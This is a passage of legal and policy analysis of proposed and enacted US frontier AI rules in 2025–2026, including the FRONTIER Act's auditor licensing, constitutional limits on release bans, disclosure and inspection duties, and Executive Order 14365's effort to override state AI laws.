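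The House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have put CAISI into law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a center under a director chosen by the Secretary, with $100 million a year authorized for 2027 to 2029. Congress would still have had to provide that money each year. In 2024, it set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. CAISI could also have charged fees to auditors and large developers, and paid technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows.

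Better pay would solve only part of the expertise problem. Hadfield argues that most knowledge about frontier models is held inside the companies, protected by trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, and the underlying engineering is public. But an official who sends test questions to a chatbot cannot tell how often real users ask them, or whether the company changed the model the next day. CAISI would need a legal right to inspect the companies, which voluntary agreements do not give it.

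The sponsors later divided the package. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Eleven bills carrying most of the original draft cleared the same committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

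The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which gives the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. The Constitution lets department heads appoint only "inferior" officers. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a health task force qualified because the health secretary could remove them and review their recommendations. The Under Secretary would probably qualify on the same basis, but the office's legality would then depend on a politician's power to overrule it.

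This matters more when the department has other interests in the industry. Commerce promotes American exports and also restricts some of them. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions about chip exports. An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, but this one shows why some legislators might hesitate to give one secretary so much power over AI companies.

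Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. The department would have 90 days to write rules and would consult Commerce before ordering a shutdown. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who could chair the Commerce Committee in the new Congress, has proposed NIST standards with testing by officials and independent experts (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

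### What the House bills ask of auditors

The June draft would have made every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. Auditors would have examined each developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers that broke the rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

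The auditor would have had to check whether the developer had followed its published safety plan, and also to judge whether the plan was good enough, which is much harder.

The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) introduced in July separates these jobs. A large developer would hire an outside firm once a year to check compliance, and that firm would not need a licence. Only a "very large" developer would need a licensed organization to assess its safety practices at least every six months. A developer counts as very large if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so an audit would be a small expense for it.

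A licensed auditor would have to assess whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no established way to calculate this. Suppose a model speeds up drug research but slightly raises the chance that someone makes a pathogen. Two competent auditors could agree on the test results and still disagree on whether to approve the developer's precautions. Applicants for a licence would have to propose their own methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether those methods were adequate.

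The timetable is slow. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the audit requirement for very large developers would start a year after the first capable auditor received a licence. Even without delays, that would be about a year and a half after enactment. If no qualified firm applied, the requirement would never start. ARI argues that no real market for independent AI assurance exists yet, so the government should do the work first and gradually hand it over to auditors it has approved. That order seems sounder, because the bill sets no fixed date for audits to begin.

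Auditors also depend for income on the companies they inspect. The July bill bars a developer from tying payment for the annual compliance audit to the result, and bars either side from holding a financial interest in the other. A developer could still drop a strict auditor and hire a more lenient one the next year. The June draft would have protected licensed auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. That protection would encourage firms to enter the market, since a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt an auditor, but it would also remove one reason for auditors to be careful.

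The main safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence, used obsolete methods or approved models that failed to meet the standard. An auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, which supports the bill, says competing auditors can improve their methods under this threat, while a statute that fixed one testing method would soon go out of date.

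Trahan's planned revision would keep the audits and extend them to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### State bills and regulatory markets

The 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers that expected to be sued would therefore have had the most reason to seek certification, and victims might have had to prove that a certified developer was still at fault.

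The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors but leaves who needs an audit to other laws. It requires auditors to enrol with a state agency, restricts conflicts of interest and lets people report misconduct. These rules would help the public identify bad auditors, but enrolment does not prove that an auditor can judge a frontier model.

Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the kind of state law that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets. The clause would stop states from adding their own audit requirements, so a weak federal auditor could leave residents of those states without a second check on developers.

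Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious arrangement called a regulatory market. The government would choose an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. It would then license several private regulators, and each developer would have to choose one. The private regulator would write the detailed technical requirements, test the developer's models and enforce compliance. The government would check whether each private regulator was achieving the outcome.

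The proposal is meant to keep political choices with elected governments while paying private experts to work out the technical details. Hadfield objects to leaving those choices to AI companies or industry standards bodies, which can end up deciding how much risk everyone else must accept.

Competition among private regulators could lead to better tests, or it could push them to offer developers the easiest ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield proposes that the government supervise private regulators based on their results. That could work for self-driving cars, because officials can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. It is less convincing for catastrophic risk. A poor private regulator might oversee several developers for years before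 anyone used a model to make a weapon, so a clean record would be little evidence that its tests worked. For these risks, officials would have to check the tests directly, perhaps by seeing whether auditors can find dangerous abilities that officials already know a model has.

### When private bodies use public power

The private nondelegation doctrine limits handing government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law because private boards only proposed prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

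More recently, in 2020, Congress gave a private authority the job of writing national safety rules for horse racing. The FTC had to approve rules that were consistent with the statute, even if it thought them unwise. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that this gave the private body too much power. Congress then let the FTC rewrite the rules, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

The timing of government review can also matter. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped a private regulator of stockbrokers from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the decision. Without the order, the firm might have gone out of business before the SEC acted.

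The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe under these cases. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements by regulation and approves the auditor's methods. The auditor reports its findings and recommends changes. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the Secretary can suspend the model. The auditor must be independent of the AI industry, so a developer would not take orders from its competitors, as the coal producers did.

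A regulatory market carries more legal risk because every developer would have to choose a private regulator, whose requirements would then bind it. Congress could reduce the risk by letting an agency change those requirements and by letting developers appeal a refusal before it took effect. Each appeal would take time, and the agency would need enough experts to reach its own conclusion. If the agency approved whatever the auditors sent it, the arrangement might still satisfy a judge, but it would give the public little protection. Private auditors can therefore do much of the testing, but the government would still have to pay for an expert office like CAISI.

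### Who can impose a fine?

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court limited how agencies can punish companies. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. An SEC administrative judge heard the case without a jury, and the agency ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. The Court held 6–3 that he had a right to a jury in federal court. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that courts of law traditionally heard. The majority included this case because the penalty was meant to punish and deter, and because the accusation closely resembled an ordinary claim of fraud.

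*Jarkesy* does not require a jury for every agency fine. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let the government fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created safety duties that did not exist at common law. The *Jarkesy* majority distinguished that case without overruling it.

Obernolte's summary of the June draft gives the maximum penalty of $1 million a day but not who would impose it. If the Commerce Department did so itself, its legal position would depend on the violation. A developer that knowingly told the public its model had passed a safety test it had failed would have a strong claim to a jury, because that is close to fraud. If the developer had merely filed an incident report two days late, the department could compare the case to *Atlas Roofing*, since no such duty existed before the statute. The developer would answer that a fine of this size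 is plainly a punishment.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this dispute by requiring the U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports, to sue for the daily penalty instead of having the department impose it. In federal court, a jury could decide whether the developer broke the law, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the judge could set the amount. A lawsuit would also be the safest way to impose the bill's larger penalty of up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order.

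*Jarkesy* concerns money penalties, so it would probably not stop the department from revoking an auditor's licence or suspending a model after holding its own hearing. Prosecuting a violation in court would take longer than an agency hearing, and government lawyers would have to explain a safety plan to jurors with no technical training. But the delay could hurt the developer more than the government, because the maximum penalty for one violation left uncorrected during two years of litigation would reach $730 million. Many developers would therefore probably comply or settle before a jury heard the case.

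## Which constitutional rights limit what developers can be ordered to do?

The First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments limit what the government can order a developer to do, whereas the right to a jury affects how it can punish one. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, so a developer can invoke it against an order not to release a model or an order to publish information about one. The Fourth restricts searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes, which can include trade secrets. Companies have these three protections against both the states and the federal government.

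### Bans on release

A rule that forbids people to publish something until an official approves it is a prior restraint. Courts distrust prior restraints even more than punishments after publication, because the public never sees what the official suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

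If releasing a model counts as speech, a release licence is a prior restraint too. The Institute for Law & AI raised this problem in its memo on existing powers, using the example of a Commerce Department order against publishing a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons. It found much uncertainty about how the First Amendment applies to export controls on software.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing how it worked. He needed the State Department's permission to share them, and it refused. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

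But the Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government settled before the rehearing. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion therefore has no legal force. Other courts adopted its reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit said the same of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing the program.

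*Corley* shows that a court can accept that code is speech and still rule against the developer. The judges allowed the order because it targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A court reviewing such an order asks whether it serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A ban on distributing a model that helps people make pathogens would have a reasonable chance of passing that test.

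### Are model weights speech?

LawAI thought the government would have a stronger case for restricting model weights than for restricting source code. It argued in a memo that weights are "purely functional" because they control what a computer does and humans cannot read them.

Rozenshtein makes the same argument in more detail. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and understand the idea behind it, but even an expert learns almost nothing from a model's billions of numerical weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. He compares weights to object code, which courts have generally declined to treat as speech.

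Rozenshtein was replying to a public comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on weights could unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. Researchers do learn a lot by exchanging and studying weights. In his answer, Rozenshtein borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to show someone how a padlock works is to hand them one to take apart, but that does not make a padlock speech. Otherwise every object would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself.

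*Governing AI R&D* also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reports that its contributors disagreed about whether California's SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that the free speech objection to it was "quite weak". These opinions are respectable but fairly few, and Rozenshtein holds a LawAI fellowship. No court appears to have decided the question.

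Even if they are right about weights, the government might not be able to ban a model's release. Rozenshtein accepts that it could not ban a video game just because nobody can read the game's object code, since players have a right to the game itself. People might similarly have a right to use a model. He replies that most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights. That is a good answer if the government bans only publishing the weights. But if an agency refuses a release licence, nobody outside the company can use the model, and a court would have to consider whether the model's answers are speech.

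### Are a model's answers speech?

Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through them. In his view, the AI system has no constitutional rights, and the user asks the question but doesn't write the answer. The developer designed the system to say almost anything, including things the developer never thought of or would reject. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own expression. He also warns that treating outputs as protected speech would threaten the safety laws he considers necessary.

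In 2025, the first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech said it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, that early in the case. The federal judge in Florida was hearing a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The parties later settled. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many chatbot outputs are protected. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) is harsher, accusing the judge of ignoring "law and logic".

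The most convincing reply to Salib relies on the rights of people who use the models. Someone who writes a political leaflet with a chatbot's help is still speaking, and *Governing AI R&D* concludes that the First Amendment probably protects generated text as the product of a tool. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the maker of an AI-assisted parody of Kamala Harris sued.

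People also have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. A chatbot's users could similarly argue that they have a right to receive its output.

A developer's own constitutional claim is strongest when the government tries to change a model's opinions. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a Colorado law that requires developers and users of AI to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI claimed that the law would force it to alter the training and answers of its Grok models to match Colorado's positions on contested subjects (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective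 Date*). It also objected to the law's disclosure duties, its vague terms, its exemption for efforts to increase diversity, and its effect on business outside Colorado.

A rule against explaining how to make a virus more lethal would be easier to defend, because it restricts dangerous instructions and not opinions. Judges might still apply their strictest test, since the rule depends on the content of the model's output. But in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, even when the advice consisted only of words.

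The finding that the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic does not help here, because it concerned the company's own public statements, not Claude's answers.

### Procedures for a release ban

The procedure officials follow to restrict a model could matter as much as whether the model is speech. *Governing AI R&D* treats limits on releasing a model openly, or on selling access to it, as an administrative prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly either approve a film or go to court and prove that the state may ban it. Later cases require only clear standards and access to a court for permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech, such as permits to use a park.

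A developer would compare a release licence to film censorship. The agency would say it was testing what a model can do, not judging its ideas. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by requiring a judge's approval before the agency acts, as Anthropic's draft bill does for suspensions. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat riskier because it lets the Secretary act first and leaves the developer to sue, although its orders are temporary. A licensing agency that could delay a decision indefinitely would be the hardest to defend.

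Export controls have mostly avoided these problems because they exempt published information. This exemption, which Harvard Law Review describes as building First Amendment values into the rules, generally keeps academic research and open-source software outside the controls. LawAI noted that the government can usually restrict unpublished commercial software much as it restricts physical goods, without a serious free speech claim. Narrowing the exemption to control openly published weights would invite the lawsuit that the exemption has so far prevented.

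### When can the government make a company speak?

Freedom of speech includes freedom not to speak, so a disclosure law also needs a constitutional justification. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), written for LawAI, sets out the three tests courts use to judge such laws.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that fact. Most disclosure laws pass this test, which allows a government to compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome.

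The *Central Hudson* test also applies to commercial speech but is stricter. It requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. If the disclosure is not commercial speech, judges normally apply strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Businesses then began to argue that other factual statements were controversial too.

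The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has not clearly settled which warnings the government can require businesses to give. In 2019 it upheld a local rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiation from phones in their pockets. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risks from AI, so developers could use the later rulings to challenge a law requiring them to describe their models as dangerous.

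*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more directly relevant. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar subjects. A lower court upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. The judges objected that the law made companies take positions on politically fraught topics. They suggested that a state could still require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

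### xAI's challenge to California

In the leading case about AI, *X.AI v. Bonta*, xAI sued on December 29, 2025 over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal information. xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague.

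In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries would help customers compare models, so they were probably commercial speech. A doctor's office, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out bias, but Bernal found nothing in the law intended to influence what models say.

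Bernal seemed inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under that stricter test, xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

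xAI, now called SpaceXAI, appealed and asked for strict scrutiny. California wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, has filed a brief making a similar argument. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to them.

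Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18, 2026, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judges' questions don't always match their votes, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came out nine days before that hearing and may matter more to frontier AI than xAI's case. One California law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Ninth Circuit allowed this requirement for emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, but not for emissions by its suppliers and customers. A second law requires companies to report the financial risks climate change poses to them. Morrison Foerster's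 *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court applied strict scrutiny to this second requirement and found it probably unconstitutional, because companies would have to predict an uncertain future and make value judgments on a politically contested subject.

The 2–1 decision is preliminary. Judge Bennett would have blocked even the requirement that companies report their own emissions. He reasoned that a disclosure does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

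### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The framework resembles the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require companies to disclose. It describes the company's own product and practices, which might matter to a customer choosing a model, and the developer can write it in its own words.

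The risk assessments are harder to defend after *Sanchez* because estimating whether a developer's next model could help someone build a weapon is a prediction, and deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgment. California could answer that these assessments concern the product a developer sells, whereas the climate reports covered topics as varied as future legislation and a company's reputation. A panel that followed *Sanchez* closely might not think this difference, though real, is enough.

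Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts and avoid making them adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For example, a law could require a developer to state which tests it ran and what results it got, without making it say whether the model is safe. *Sanchez* also implies that a safety requirement might be easier to defend than a reporting requirement, because the judges faulted California for compelling speech when it could have regulated emissions directly. By the same reasoning, a state could require developers to test their models, since testing is conduct, and then ask for the results.

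A requirement to report incidents privately is easier to defend constitutionally. SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to tell a state office about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. The report concerns something that has already happened, and the developer does not have to tell its customers anything or take a side in a public debate. A company also cannot refuse on the ground that a report might incriminate it, because the privilege against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals.

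Keeping the reports confidential would not by itself make such a law constitutional. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. The court objected that companies had to "opine" on the risk. An incident reporting rule would face the same objection if it required developers to speculate about what their models might do next.

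### Inspecting a developer

If officials doubt a company's report and want to inspect its records or computers, the Fourth Amendment usually requires them to get a warrant or give the company a chance to object first. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed an exception for closely regulated industries, upholding a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts. Inspections under this exception must serve a substantial public interest and be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute authorizing them must limit their timing, place and scope.

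The Court took a narrower view in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotel keeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck down that rule 5–4 because hotels could not challenge a demand before facing punishment. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards.

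Frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation, so officials probably could not rely on *Burger* today. Their best argument is that legislators regulate frontier models because they see a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare," which the *Patel* majority did not see in running a hotel. If Congress passed a detailed licensing law, a court might eventually accept AI as a fifth closely regulated industry.

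Congress can avoid that risk by having an agency demand records by subpoena and letting the developer ask a judge to narrow the demand before facing any penalty. If officials feared that someone would delete the evidence, they could secure it while the judge decided. In a real emergency, they would not need a warrant.

An audit required by law may be a search under the Fourth Amendment even if a private auditor conducts it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. It upheld the tests because of the danger from impaired train crews. A developer could similarly argue that an audit under the FRONTIER Act is a search, but a court would probably find the audit reasonable if it came at predictable times and covered only safety.

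### Trade secrets as property

Inspection and disclosure laws may also expose trade secrets, which are valuable only while competitors don't have them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to sell them. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that companies' trade secrets would stay confidential, so the government would owe compensation for disclosing those submitted in that period. After 1978, companies submitted data knowing that the agency could disclose much of it. Monsanto had no claim to compensation for the disclosure of data it submitted on those terms in return for permission to sell a dangerous product.

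A licensing statute could offer developers the same bargain by telling them in advance what the government might publish. But in a 2015 case about raisins, the Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. It distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins are not dangerous pesticides. Developers would therefore argue that a chatbot is an ordinary product, against the government's argument that a frontier model could be dangerous.

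Lower courts have reached different results. In 2002 the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected drug makers' broad challenge to an Oregon law that allowed some publication of their pricing information.

The usual remedy for a taking is money, so a trade secret claim may make a law expensive without stopping it. The cost could still be prohibitive, since publishing a leading model's weights might destroy billions of dollars in value. Requiring confidential submission is legally much safer than requiring publication, because the company keeps its secret. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, which would let the Department of Energy demand weights and training data, would be easier to defend if it guaranteed confidentiality and the department could protect the files from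 theft. SB 53 reduces the problem for published frameworks by letting developers redact trade secrets.

### Which duties would survive a challenge?

The ratings below roughly compare the main duties in current proposals, assuming a carefully written law. The Ninth Circuit's decision on xAI's appeal could change the ratings for public disclosure.

| Duty | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report past incidents privately to the state | Firm | The report contains facts and no opinions |
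| Produce records after a chance to object | Firm | *Patel* expressly leaves this open |
| Publish facts about training data or tests | Fairly firm | Customers can use the facts to compare models |
| Publish a safety framework | Contested, but defensible | It describes the company's own policies, though some parts involve judgment |
| Publish predictions of catastrophic risk | Contested, and weaker after *Sanchez* | The developer must make value-laden forecasts |
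| Obtain approval before releasing a model | Contested | Courts have not decided whether weights or answers are speech |
| Let the state publish trade secrets | Contested | The state may have to pay compensation |
| Admit inspectors at any time without a warrant | Likely to fail for now | AI is not yet a closely regulated industry |
| Obtain approval before publishing research papers | Likely to fail | Papers are plainly speech, so this is a classic prior restraint |
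| Make a model favour the government's opinions | Likely to fail | The government may not prescribe a private speaker's viewpoint |

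## Can the president or the courts set aside state AI laws without Congress?

A First Amendment lawsuit might remove one duty from a state AI law, but the Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI much more broadly. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so it directs federal officials to sue states, withhold money from them and write federal policies that might override their laws.

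### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both put their main duties on frontier developers that earn more than $500 million a year.

Under SB 53, such a company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The law sets no minimum safety standard, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, a company must keep the commitments in its framework or revise the framework. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Every quarter, it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

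SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but stolen weights or a model that escapes control count only if someone is killed or injured. The Hugging Face breach therefore might not have qualified, even if the model was large enough. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition.

The RAISE Act follows much the same pattern, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

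### What the executive order asks for

| Who must act | Task | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sue states over their AI laws | The Constitution, or a federal law that conflicts with the state's |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws | None needed, because a list binds nobody |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states on the list | The 2021 statute that created the broadband programme |
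| All agencies | Look for other grants they could withhold | Each grant's own statute |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national reporting standard that overrides state ones | Presumably the Communications Act of 1934 |
| FTC | Explain when state laws conflict with the ban on deception | Section 5 of the FTC Act |

The order names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. A draft leaked in November 2025 had also criticised SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thought that removing those passages made SB 53 a probable target instead of a virtually certain one.

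Much of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list, which was to provide referrals to the Justice Department and identify the states that would lose broadband money. The Commerce Department had to publish the list by March 11, 2026, and missed the deadline. Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365’s Impact On AI Regulation* (2026) found that the broadband notice had not appeared either, and that the FCC had not begun its proceeding because it was waiting for the list. It is unclear whether the list, the notice or the proceeding followed later in the year.

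### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. Its members come from the Justice Department's senior offices, its Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The department set up another AI task force in November, but that one is meant to police AI misuse, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

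In an interview for MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that the president has no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws without Congress. That overstates the limit if he meant that the Justice Department cannot sue. The federal government has often sued states that it accuses of violating federal law, as it did in 2010 over Arizona's immigration statute.

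The task force has more trouble finding a federal law that state AI laws contradict. Bullock expected "slim pickings" because there was so little federal AI regulation. He also pointed out that a company harmed by an invalid state law can sue without the government's help, and that none had yet brought a preemption suit against the best-known state AI laws.

### Conditions on broadband money

In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which funds fast internet for places that lack it. The Commerce Department allocated shares to the states and territories in 2023. In June 2025 it withdrew approval for spending on anything except building networks, which left an estimated $21 billion without an approved use. The order would deny that money to states with onerous AI laws.

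The main objection is that Congress wrote a formula for dividing the money and did not let the department withhold it for unrelated reasons. To connect AI laws to the funding, the order claims that a patchwork of them threatens the networks BEAD pays for. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a law that makes OpenAI publish a safety framework has no obvious effect on a company laying cable in rural Mississippi.

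States could also invoke the Constitution's Spending Clause. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state conditions on federal money clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, and the conditions must relate to the money's purpose. A condition about AI that the president added four years after Congress approved the money is hard to defend under either requirement.

The Transportation Department tried something similar in 2025, when it required states to help enforce federal immigration law as a condition of receiving transport grants. That November, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the condition exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Spending Clause.

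A state suing over BEAD would face obstacles that the states in Rhode Island did not. The BEAD statute exempts the department's decisions from the APA, so a state would find it harder to attack them as arbitrary. In lawsuits brought under the statute, judges can essentially correct only corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state might avoid that limit by arguing that the department had acted outside the statute, but courts accept this argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock thought states would have at least a decent chance of winning but declined to predict more.

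The order's instruction about other grants could involve much more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it through programmes that leave agencies some discretion. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, agencies were to consider requiring states that already have AI laws to sign binding agreements. Under a leaked draft, these states would promise not to enforce the laws in any year they took the money. Some grant statutes may give officials enough discretion to impose such a condition, so the outcome would depend on the grant.

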